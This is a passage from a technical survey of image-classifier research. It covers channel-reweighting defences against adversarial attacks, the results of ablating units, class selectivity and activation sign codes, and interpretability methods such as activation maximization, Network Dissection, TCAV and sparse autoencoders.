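A later method, element-wise activation scaling (EWAS), shows the same weakness more clearly. *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) argues that scaling a whole channel by one number can destroy useful information, so EWAS gives each position in each channel its own factor. As in CAS, the factors are the weights that an added linear classifier uses for the class it predicts. In ResNet-18, EWAS worked best after the 15th layer, at the start of the last block.

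EWAS appeared to raise the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against one attack from 44.7% to 82.4%, which is close to the accuracy on clean images. But that attack put a weight of only 0.01 on fooling the added classifier. In an appendix with results for larger weights, accuracy was 46.8% at a weight of 10.

| Method | Attack ignores the module | Attack gives it some weight | Most damaging setting | Same training without the method |
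|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 88.5% | 49.8% | 45.3% | 46.6% |
| CIFS | 52.6% | 51.2% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
| EWAS | 85.3% | 64.8% | 46.7% | 44.3% |

All figures in the table are for PGD-20 on ResNet-18. The third column uses a weight of 2 for CAS and CIFS and 0.01 for EWAS. EWAS keeps an advantage of about 2 percentage points under the most damaging setting, but this shrinks to 0.1 points in a wider network.

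### Does channel reweighting still help in newer tests?

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, retested CAS and CIFS alongside several newer methods. They used AutoAttack to test every combination of two networks, three image datasets and three versions of adversarial training. In all 18 combinations, both CAS and CIFS made the network less robust than the same training without them.

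Earlier AutoAttack results were mixed. Bai and colleagues found that CAS raised accuracy from 41.9% to 44.7% at the end of training. Yan and colleagues used a shortened version of AutoAttack and found that CAS lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 42.7%, while CIFS raised it to 46.2%. The 2026 comparison comes from researchers proposing a competing method, but it covers far more conditions and uses the original code and recommended settings for the older methods. A better attack on the added modules could only have lowered the CAS and CIFS results further.

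Some newer methods keep the channels that CAS and CIFS would suppress. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* that activations responsible for errors still contain useful information about the class. Their method, FSR, separates these activations from the rest and corrects them with a small added network.

The method that Gonçalves and colleagues propose, A3, adapts the scaling idea behind SCALE from work on unfamiliar inputs. A learned mask divides the channels into two groups. If $s_1$ is the total size of all activations and $s_2$ the total in the masked group, the method calculates

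$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)} .$$

The method then multiplies the masked channels by $1-f$ and the others by $f$. If the masked group accounts for 100 of a total of 1,000, $f$ is about 0.67, so the masked channels keep about a third of their strength and the others about two thirds. During training, the method also computes an amplified version, using multipliers of $1+f$ and $2-f$, and penalises the network whenever the weakened version has the higher loss. After training, only the weakened version makes predictions.

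The table gives AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small ImageNet pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 44.28% | 21.26% | 16.42% |
| With CAS | 43.40% | 20.12% | 15.19% |
| With CIFS | 43.65% | 20.41% | 15.73% |
| With FSR | 45.92% | 21.94% | 16.60% |
| With A3 | 47.28% | 24.36% | 18.25% |

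A3 improved robust accuracy in all 18 combinations, by between 0.9 and 4.3 percentage points. So a method that rescales channels can still help. A further experiment suggests that the rescaling itself contributes little of this:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, rescaling switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
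| Trained with A3, masked channels set to zero | 85.04% | 51.02% | 46.55% |
| Trained with A3, only masked channels kept | 32.40% | 19.65% | 15.13% |
| Trained with A3, rescaling as designed | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Against AutoAttack, the complete method gained 3.0 points over adversarial training alone, and 2.4 of these remained with the rescaling switched off, so training with A3 had evidently made the rest of the network more robust. The rescaling appears to help much more against PGD-20, but most of that advantage disappears under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack. Gonçalves and colleagues confirmed that longer and larger attacks did more damage, as expected, and found no sign that the module was merely obstructing the attack's search for adversarial examples. AutoAttack still gives the lower figure and is the better guide to robustness.

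The rows with masked channels test the idea of suppression directly. Removing these channels barely changed the network's accuracy on clean images, so they resemble the unneeded channels that CAS aims to suppress. Yet removing them made the network very slightly less robust.

*MeanSparse* (2024) changes activations without identifying which channels matter for a class. After adversarial training, it calculates each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images. Before every activation function, it then blocks variations around the mean that are smaller than a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. An attacker can no longer use many small changes, while larger responses still pass through. *MeanSparse* reports higher robust accuracy than the best earlier networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, without a loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

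### Must attacked and clean images have the same pattern?

Bai and colleagues expected a network to be more robust when attacked images produce channel activity more like that of clean images. Adversarial training is consistent with this, since it improves robustness and makes the two patterns more similar.

Two later methods, EWAS and A3, do not fit it. With EWAS, the patterns of clean and attacked images differed more than with adversarial training alone, even though robust accuracy was slightly higher. In the A3 experiments, clean and attacked images had similar distributions of activation strengths under adversarial training alone, but with A3, attacked images developed a separate group of weak activations, which the rescaling pushed close to zero.

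The linear head assigns each class a region that contains many different activation patterns. An attacked photograph of a cat can therefore have weaker fur and shine activations than the clean photograph and still be classified as a cat, provided that no other class scores higher.

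## Does a correct prediction depend on particular channels?

In the A3 experiments, setting one group of channels to zero barely changed the network's accuracy. This is an example of ablation, which means fixing a unit or channel at one value, usually zero, and measuring how much the network's performance drops. From here on, "unit" means a unit of a fully connected layer or a whole channel of a convolutional layer.

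The cat photograph from the first section has the feature vector (4, 1, 0, 2) for fur, snout, wheels and shine. Setting the fur channel to zero lowers the cat logit from 5 to 1 and the dog logit from 3 to 1, and raises the car logit from −2 to 2, so the network predicts "car". Setting the wheel channel to zero changes nothing because its activation is already zero, so this kind of ablation can't show that the correct answer depends on the wheel channel staying off.

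### Class selectivity

Many early attempts to explain networks looked for units with a clear preference for one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether such units matter most. They measured the preference with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}} .$$

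Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. If the wheel channel averages 5 for cars and 0 for cats and dogs, its selectivity is 1, the highest possible value. If the fur channel averages 4 for cats, 3 for dogs and 0 for cars, its selectivity is (4 − 1.5)/(4 + 1.5), or about 0.45. The fur channel separates animals from cars very well, so a unit with moderate selectivity can still carry a lot of information about the class.

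Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much its removal raised the test loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. On ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more harm than removing others.

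Depth probably accounts for part of the negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance. Units in later layers were more selective, and removing them did less damage, so mixing all layers together makes selective units look unimportant. When Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately, they found the negative relationship mainly in early layers and no relationship in later ones.

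They also removed more and more units in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost training accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. They attribute this to memorising taking up more of a network's capacity, which makes a random removal more likely to hit something the network uses. Robustness to ablation was also related to accuracy on new images when no labels were false. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy.

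Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might give a misleading picture of the network.

### Losses that the average hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit test but measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but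 removing a single unit from that layer never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The two studies agree once we account for overall accuracy being an average over classes. A 23-point drop in accuracy on one of 365 equally large classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. A unit with a selectivity of 1 outputs zero for every class except its preferred one, so setting it to zero can't change predictions for images of the other classes. In a network with 1,000 equally large classes, removing the unit can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, even if the network then misclassifies every image of the preferred class. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts the overall drop in accuracy, but found that it predicts a unit's largest drop in any one class fairly well.

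Removing any part of a network's activations is likely to lower accuracy on some class by chance, so the largest loss in any class has to be compared with a baseline. Zhou and colleagues compared removing single units with removing random directions in activation space. To remove a random direction, they rotated the activations at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and reversed the rotation. Removing a unit tended to lower accuracy on the most affected class more than removing a random direction did, so the information about particular classes is partly aligned with individual units.

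Correct classification of a class usually depends on several units. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, starting with those whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

A unit's selectivity for each class doesn't reliably predict which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction. It was right for only 38% of the units in networks it had not trained on, though that is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

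### Why ablation can mislead

A unit can look unimportant because another unit does the same job. Suppose the example network had two identical fur channels, each with half the original weights. Removing one would give logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for car, so the answer would still be "cat", but removing both would change it to "car". Testing the channels one at a time would therefore suggest that fur doesn't matter. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing units one at a time suggested that selectivity was unimportant, while removing many together suggested that it was mildly beneficial.

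Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance, because the rest of the network learned to work with that unit present and may find a substitute if training continues. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested this for individual connection weights rather than whole units. They removed the largest 10% of the weights from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, then retrained the rest. Accuracy remained 10% to 20% below its original level. Most of this lasting loss came from removing weights in a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. When they removed other groups of large weights, retraining restored almost all the accuracy.

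Ablation can also produce combinations of activations that no image produces, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. The choice of the fixed value therefore matters. In Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero, probably because the average switches a channel on for images where it is normally off. If the wheel channel averaged 2 over all photographs, fixing it at 2 would eliminate the cat photograph's lead over dog.

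### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what a particular trained network loses. It can't show whether a network has to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding the selectivity index to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} - \alpha\, S .$$

$S$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units of each layer and then over all layers except the final one. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ encourages it.

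| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Down 0.5 points |
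| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1 point |

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet-18, even the smallest value of $\alpha$ tested had a significant effect, and a value of 5 reduced accuracy to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity. These sums had also become less selective, so the networks had lost selectivity in general, but the sums in the last two convolutional layers hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because the linear head needs some combination of units that distinguishes each class, not necessarily a single unit.

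This is compatible with the damage Zhou and colleagues found. An ordinary network may need its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, while a network trained differently could recognise them from a combination of less selective units.

### Groups of units

If classes depend on combinations of units, it makes sense to study units in groups. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and handwritten Japanese characters. Removing a small share of a layer's units changed all three networks little, but removing a random half hurt some classes far more than others. In one such test on the Japanese characters, one class lost 30.9 points and another only 0.4.

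Meyes and colleagues then mapped the units, placing those that responded similarly to the test images close together. Units that responded to the same class formed clusters. But the most active units for a class were often not the most selective ones, and the units whose removal did the most damage formed another pattern. The researchers concluded that no single measure captures what a unit does for the network.

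More recent studies have extended group ablation to transformers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looks for circuits, which are sets of connected units that represent a visual concept. Removing the circuits from vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points on average, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random units. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) removed 26 units specific to classical music and jazz. This affected genre recognition more than removing random units did, and recognition of country and pop improved. The units had presumably caused the model to misclassify some country and pop pieces.

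A unit can respond strongly to a class without helping the network predict it. For each of ten classes, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) identified the combination of units in a vision transformer whose activity correlated most strongly with that class. In the deeper half of the network, removing this combination hurt a randomly chosen other class more than the class it correlated with. The paper suggests that some hidden units represent a class while making the network less likely to predict it, much as some nerve cells dampen the feature they detect. The test used only ten images per class.

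The number of units a network can lose also depends on where they are. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) examined a model that describes pictures in words. For pictures of dogs, masking 70 of the 9,216 units in the module that links vision to language reduced the match between picture and description by 30%. A similar effect in the vision encoder required masking 20,000 of its 239,616 units. The encoder seems to have many more units that can stand in for one another.

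### Does the on/off pattern identify the class?

Another way to describe the combination is to record only which units are active, using a binary code with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. In the four-channel example, this code doesn't determine the class, because the cat vector (4, 1, 0, 2) and the dog vector (1, 4, 0, 2) both have the code (1, 1, 0, 1).

Real networks have many more units, and their codes are much more informative. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) recorded the codes of whole networks trained on MNIST. Nearly every training image had its own code, but images of the same digit had similar codes. In five convolutional networks, giving each new image the most common label among the training images with the nearest codes classified 98.6% to 99.5% of images correctly. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*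 (2022) examined the codes of single layers and found that in the deeper layers of fully connected networks, most examples of a class share exactly the same code.

*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the nearest-code test to 540 networks, including vision transformers and networks whose activations can be negative. For these, the code records whether each activation is positive or negative. The codes of the last hidden layer alone gave about the same accuracy as the full network if the network was wide and deep enough. The classes had not collapsed in these networks, so neural collapse doesn't explain the result.

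As with a linear probe, this shows that the code contains the class, not that the head relies on it. Göring and colleagues therefore split each logit into a part that depends only on the code and a remainder. For ReLU features, let $a_k$ be 1 if channel $k$ is active and 0 if not, and let $\bar h_k$ be the channel's average activation when it is active. Then

$$z_c = \Big(\sum_k w_{ck}\,a_k\,\bar h_k + b_c\Big) + \sum_k w_{ck}\,a_k\,(h_k-\bar h_k) .$$

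Suppose the averages are 3 for fur, 1.5 for snout and 2 for shine. The code (1, 1, 0, 1) then gives logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for car. This ranking is right for the cat photograph but wrong for (1, 4, 0, 2), where the deviations from the averages reverse the order. With many channels, such deviations partly cancel. If the channels tend to favour the same class, quadrupling their number roughly quadruples the part of the margin that comes from the averages but only doubles the part that comes from the deviations. In sufficiently wide and deep fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, using only the part from the averages changed fewer than 10% of the predictions.

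Göring and colleagues replaced every activation strength in every layer with a random number while keeping the original signs. ResNet-18 still classified 93% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Fully connected networks trained on images of house numbers lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy with ReLU, but only about 2 with an activation function that treats positive and negative values symmetrically. Flipping the signs of 20% of the units reduced every network's accuracy to about chance.

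The comparison is biased towards making the signs look more important. In the test with random strengths, the researchers restored the original signs at every later layer, but they let the damage from flipped signs spread. In a ReLU network, flipping a sign also creates a negative activation, which later layers would otherwise never receive. The results are still compatible with ResNet-50's failure in Yıldırım's experiment, because the batch averages used there also overwrote the zeros, erasing the on/off pattern.

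Similar codes within a class also seem to matter for accuracy on new images. Göring and colleagues trained fully connected networks and penalized them for giving similar codes to images of the same class. With three of four activation functions, the networks still classified at least 97% of the training images correctly, but test accuracy fell sharply, to about 40% in one example. The penalty may also have changed other properties of the features.

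All of this evidence concerns similar codes, but Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) make a stronger claim about exact codes in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*. They collect the codes that a class's training images produce and describe them with polynomial equations that hold for those codes and no others. Their theorem states that a network assigns an input to a class if and only if the input's code satisfies the equations for that class. The proof assumes that two classes never share a code, but the cat and dog vectors above share one.

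Yerrapati and colleagues applied the method to an MNIST network with 64 and 16 units in its two hidden layers. Judging by the output weights, no digit relied on a single hidden unit. For example, one unit counted strongly toward the digit 3 and another counted against it. They report that images of the same digit tend to have similar codes, but not how accurately the codes alone classify new images. Exact matching would probably work poorly, because 80 units allow about 10²⁴ different codes and MNIST has only about 6,000 training images per digit. A new image of a 3 could easily have a code that no training image produced.

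## How can one find out what a channel or a direction stands for?

The channels in the cat example had names such as fur and wheels. The channels in a real network are just unlabeled numbers, so researchers have to work out what, if anything, each one responds to.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) separates methods that observe activations from methods that change them. Observation can show, for example, that a channel is active on most photographs with fur. Such a correlation suggests a hypothesis, which an intervention can test by changing one thing and measuring what else changes. The intervention tests only the link between what is changed and what is measured. Blurring part of a photograph and measuring a channel shows what drives the channel, but not whether the channel affects the predicted class.

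### Images that strongly activate a channel

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through a trained network and keep the few that activate a channel most. A person or a language model then describes what these top images have in common. What they share is only correlated with high activation, so if all the top images show dogs on lawns, the channel may respond to dogs, to grass or to both. Top images also cover only the extreme end of the channel's range. Ten of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet reveal little about the moderate activations that make up most feature vectors.

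One can also construct an image that excites the channel. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whichever direction raises the activation. Both methods look for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x\in\mathcal X} a_k(x),$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of channel $k$ for image $x$. For top images, $\mathcal X$ is a fixed collection, and for an optimised image it is the set of all possible images. Optimisation is an intervention on the input, so it connects pixels to the channel but not the channel to the class. An unrestricted search tends to end in noise like that of adversarial examples. Researchers therefore limit the pixel values, and either shift the image slightly between steps or force it to be smooth. These restrictions also shape the picture, which may resemble nothing in the data. If a channel responds to two different things, the picture may show only one of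 them.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, demonstrated that a developer can replace a channel's top images while leaving most of its behaviour intact. They continued training an AlexNet with the loss

$$\alpha L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{keep}} .$$

The first term penalised every training image that activated a channel of the last convolutional layer more strongly than 100 chosen pictures of goldfish did. The second term kept the predicted probabilities close to their original values.

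Afterwards, goldfish appeared among the top ten images of many channels and filled all ten places for some. Yet the channels still ranked images in much the same order. The average Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.65, so about 83% of image pairs kept their order. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The optimised images hardly changed, and one of them still suggested cats even though most of that channel's top images now showed goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues hadn't tried to change the optimised images, so the lack of change doesn't show that these images are more trustworthy.

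In another attack, they made the top images of 200 units more balanced between men and women, while the gender bias in the network's predictions barely changed. Someone relying on the top images would have thought the network had become fairer. These mismatches required deliberate training, so the experiments show that top images can misrepresent a network's behaviour, but not how often they do so in ordinary networks.

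### Where the evidence for a class lies

A class activation map assigns the evidence for one class to positions in the image. Let $f_k(p)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$ of the last convolutional layer, and $P$ the number of positions. Putting each channel's average over the positions into the logit formula and exchanging the two sums gives

$$z_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_p f_k(p) + b_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \underbrace{\sum_k w_{ck}\,f_k(p)}_{M_c(p)} + b_c .$$

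The inner sum $M_c(p)$ is the map. Its average over all positions, plus the constant, equals the logit. In their work on locating objects, Zhou and colleagues summed over positions instead of averaging, which only changes the scale, and then enlarged the map to the size of the image.

Suppose the grid for the cat photograph has only two cells, with the cat on the left and a shiny object on the right:

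| Cell | Fur | Snout | Wheels | Shine | Cat map | Dog map | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The left cell, which contains the animal, and the right cell contribute equally to cat's lead over dog. The cat map is four times as high on the left, but the left cell also supports "dog". A map for a single class can therefore make a region look more decisive than it is, because the prediction depends on the margin between classes. Subtracting the rival class's map avoids this problem.

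Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest connected area with values above 20% of the map's maximum. With five guesses per image, a modified GoogLeNet failed to give the right class with a good box for 43.0% of the ImageNet validation images, although it was trained without boxes. A method based on pixel gradients failed for 50.6%. The maps therefore locate objects fairly well, but coarsely. A cell in a late layer also receives input from a large part of the image, so a high value may come from pixels that aren't directly beneath it.

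### Matching channels to named concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming of channels in *Network Dissection*. Their method needs images in which people have marked where each concept appears. They assembled a collection of these images, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes.

For each channel, the method finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is the marked area in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the area that people labelled with concept $c$, the overlap score is

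$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|} .$$

A score of 1 means the two areas are identical. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector if its score for some concept exceeds 0.04, and name it after the concept with the highest score.

This threshold is low. Suppose a channel marks 2,000 pixels, the concept covers 10,000, and 600 pixels are in both. The score is 600/11,400, or about 0.05, so the channel counts as a detector even though 70% of the area it marks lies outside the concept.

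Bau and colleagues asked people to judge labels for those channels of an AlexNet that human observers had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer, the judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few concepts for the simple patterns that first-layer channels respond to. The method can only assign labels from Broden's list, and it labeled one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

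*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the most interpretable network by this measure, only a small fraction of the units pass the 4% threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. It also points out that overlap doesn't show whether a unit helps the network recognise the concept. The overlap score is a correlation, so testing the unit's role requires an ablation, like the removal of the bed unit described earlier.

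In another experiment, Bau and colleagues compared individual channels with random directions. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network lost no ability to tell classes apart. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Channels therefore match nameable concepts much better than random directions do, and accuracy doesn't require this match. The result doesn't show whether carefully chosen directions would match concepts even better.

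### Class patterns across many channels

Inspecting channels one by one is slow, and classes depend on combinations of channels. ChannelExplorer, a visualisation tool by Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues, shows many channels and images together in three views of a layer.

The scatterplot uses a technique named UMAP to place images with similar channel values close together on a flat page. The overlap matrix compares only the most active channels. If $S_i$ is the set of most active channels for image $i$, the overlap of two images is

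$$J_{ij} = \frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|} .$$

If two images each have 20 such channels and share 10 of them, their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The heat map has a row for each channel, sorted by how far apart the classes lie on that channel, and a column for each image, grouped by class. A channel that responds to a single class appears as a stripe across that class's columns.

In InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, tiger sharks and great white sharks shared many active channels, and their clusters overlapped in a scatterplot. All nine graduate students in a user test picked the two sharks as the most easily confused pair. The students agreed much less about which layers caused the classifier to confuse classes.

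The scatterplot also exposed wrong labels. Fifty images labelled "tiger cat" formed two clusters in the late layers, one of which consisted of tigers. These wrong labels may partly explain the class's high error rate in Singla and colleagues' study. But two clusters don't always indicate a mistake. The images labelled "ox" split into muskoxen and bulls, and the label was correct for both.

All three views show correlations, and each discards information. A flat scatterplot can separate images that are close in the full space, and the overlap ignores how strongly the channels respond. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues tested the heat map's ranking by removing the lowest-ranked 74% of the channels, which did not lower their accuracy measure on ImageNet. They warn that a channel that looks useless for the displayed classes may still matter for other classes.

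### Several meanings in one channel

No single name fits some channels because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Ablating such a unit removes its response to all three at once.

Superposition is a leading explanation. The hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has channels by giving each feature a direction, and that these directions overlap. Five features can share two channels if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon:

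| Feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Ocean | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Wheel | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Grass | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Channel 2 is active for violins and oceans, so it looks polysemantic. A later layer can still recover a single feature by taking the dot product of the activations with each of the five directions, subtracting 0.31, and replacing negative results with zero. For an image with only a violin, the dot products are 1 for violin, 0.31 for dog and ocean, and −0.81 for wheel and grass. After the subtraction, only violin is still positive, at 0.69.

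The scheme fails when features occur together. An image containing a dog and an ocean gives activations of (0.19, 0.59). The dot products are 0.62 for violin, 0.19 for both dog and ocean, and −0.5 for the others, so the later layer detects a violin and misses the dog and the ocean. Superposition is therefore useful only if most features are absent from most images.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in small networks trained to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, and features of equal importance formed shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra. The paper warns that this geometry may be partly specific to the toy model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives part of the geometry mathematically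 and shows that groups of features can form tight frames, the evenly spread arrangement that also describes collapsed class means. Neither paper establishes how much of the polysemanticity in real image classifiers comes from superposition.

### Concept vectors

If features are directions, one can start with a concept and look for its direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this method as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user supplies images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear probe learns to separate the two groups by their activations $h$ in a chosen layer. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the side with the concept images.

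For an image $x$ of class $c$, the sensitivity to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla_h z_c(x)\cdot v ,$$

the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.8 for stripes and zebras means that a tiny push towards stripes raises the zebra logit for 80% of zebra images. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0 as a mostly negative one and near 0.5 as neutral.

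The vector comes from a correlation. The derivative approximates the effect of a very small change to the activations, which may differ from the effect of removing the concept altogether.

The TCAV score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. In the penultimate layer, the gradient is the class's weight vector, so $S(x)$ is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1, however small the effect is.

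Any two groups of images yield a vector, even if the "concept" images are chosen at random. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* therefore repeats the procedure and accepts a concept only if a statistical test rules out an average score of 0.5. The usual way to do this, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), is to draw several sets of random images and average the resulting scores.

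Averaging doesn't help if the vectors systematically point the wrong way. Suppose a concept raises only channel 1, while changes in lighting add the same random amount to channels 1 and 2. A good probe subtracts channel 2 to cancel the lighting, so its vector is (1, −1), although the concept moves the activations along (1, 0). If the class's logit is $h_1 + 2h_2$, the concept raises it but moving along the probe's vector lowers it, so TCAV would give the concept's influence the wrong sign.

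*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found errors of this kind in practice and concluded that widely used probe vectors can give arbitrary TCAV scores. In a test with artificial birds whose parts were known, noise in the probe vectors made a VGG16 appear negatively sensitive to wings when the true sensitivity was positive. Vectors that follow how the activations change with the concept gave the correct sign. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that concept vectors can be inconsistent between layers, mix related concepts and depend on where in the image the concept appears.

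### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations alone. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on activations from a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network that correctly classified 92.2% of test photographs from 70 aircraft families. Each input $x$ was the list of 768 channel values at one of the 49 positions in the last layer before averaging.

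The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $z$, with 8,192 entries in this case, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Sharma averaged both terms over their entries and set $\lambda$ to 0.01. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The autoencoder describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set.

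The rule for reading features from the pentagon is an encoder of this form, with every constant set to −0.31, so an autoencoder can make the same kind of mistake when features occur together. The learned set may also not include the concept one is looking for, as Cirillo and colleagues point out.

Sharma's autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations. Several features had recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings, but none responded only to its theme. A landing gear feature, for example, also responded to engines. These names came from the images that activated each feature most strongly, so they have the same weakness as the names of channels.

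### What sets a feature off?

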